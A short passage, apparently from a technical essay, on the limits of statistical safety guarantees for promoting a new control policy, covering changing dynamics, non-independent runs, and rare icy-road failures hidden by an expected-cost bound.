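The dynamics must also stay the same. If the engineer records the baseline in summer and promotes a candidate in winter, the recordings don't show how the candidate will brake on ice. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees become approximate when the environment changes, and Tangri and Calliess leave changing dynamics to future work. They also assume independent runs, which excludes many machines that operate continuously without resets.

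Finally, the guarantee limits only the expected cost, so a policy that always collides on icy roads can still satisfy it if icy roads are rare. A separate budget for icy roads would rule this out, but the engineer would need enough icy runs to test it. If one run in a hundred is icy, collecting 300 icy runs would take about 30,000 runs in total.
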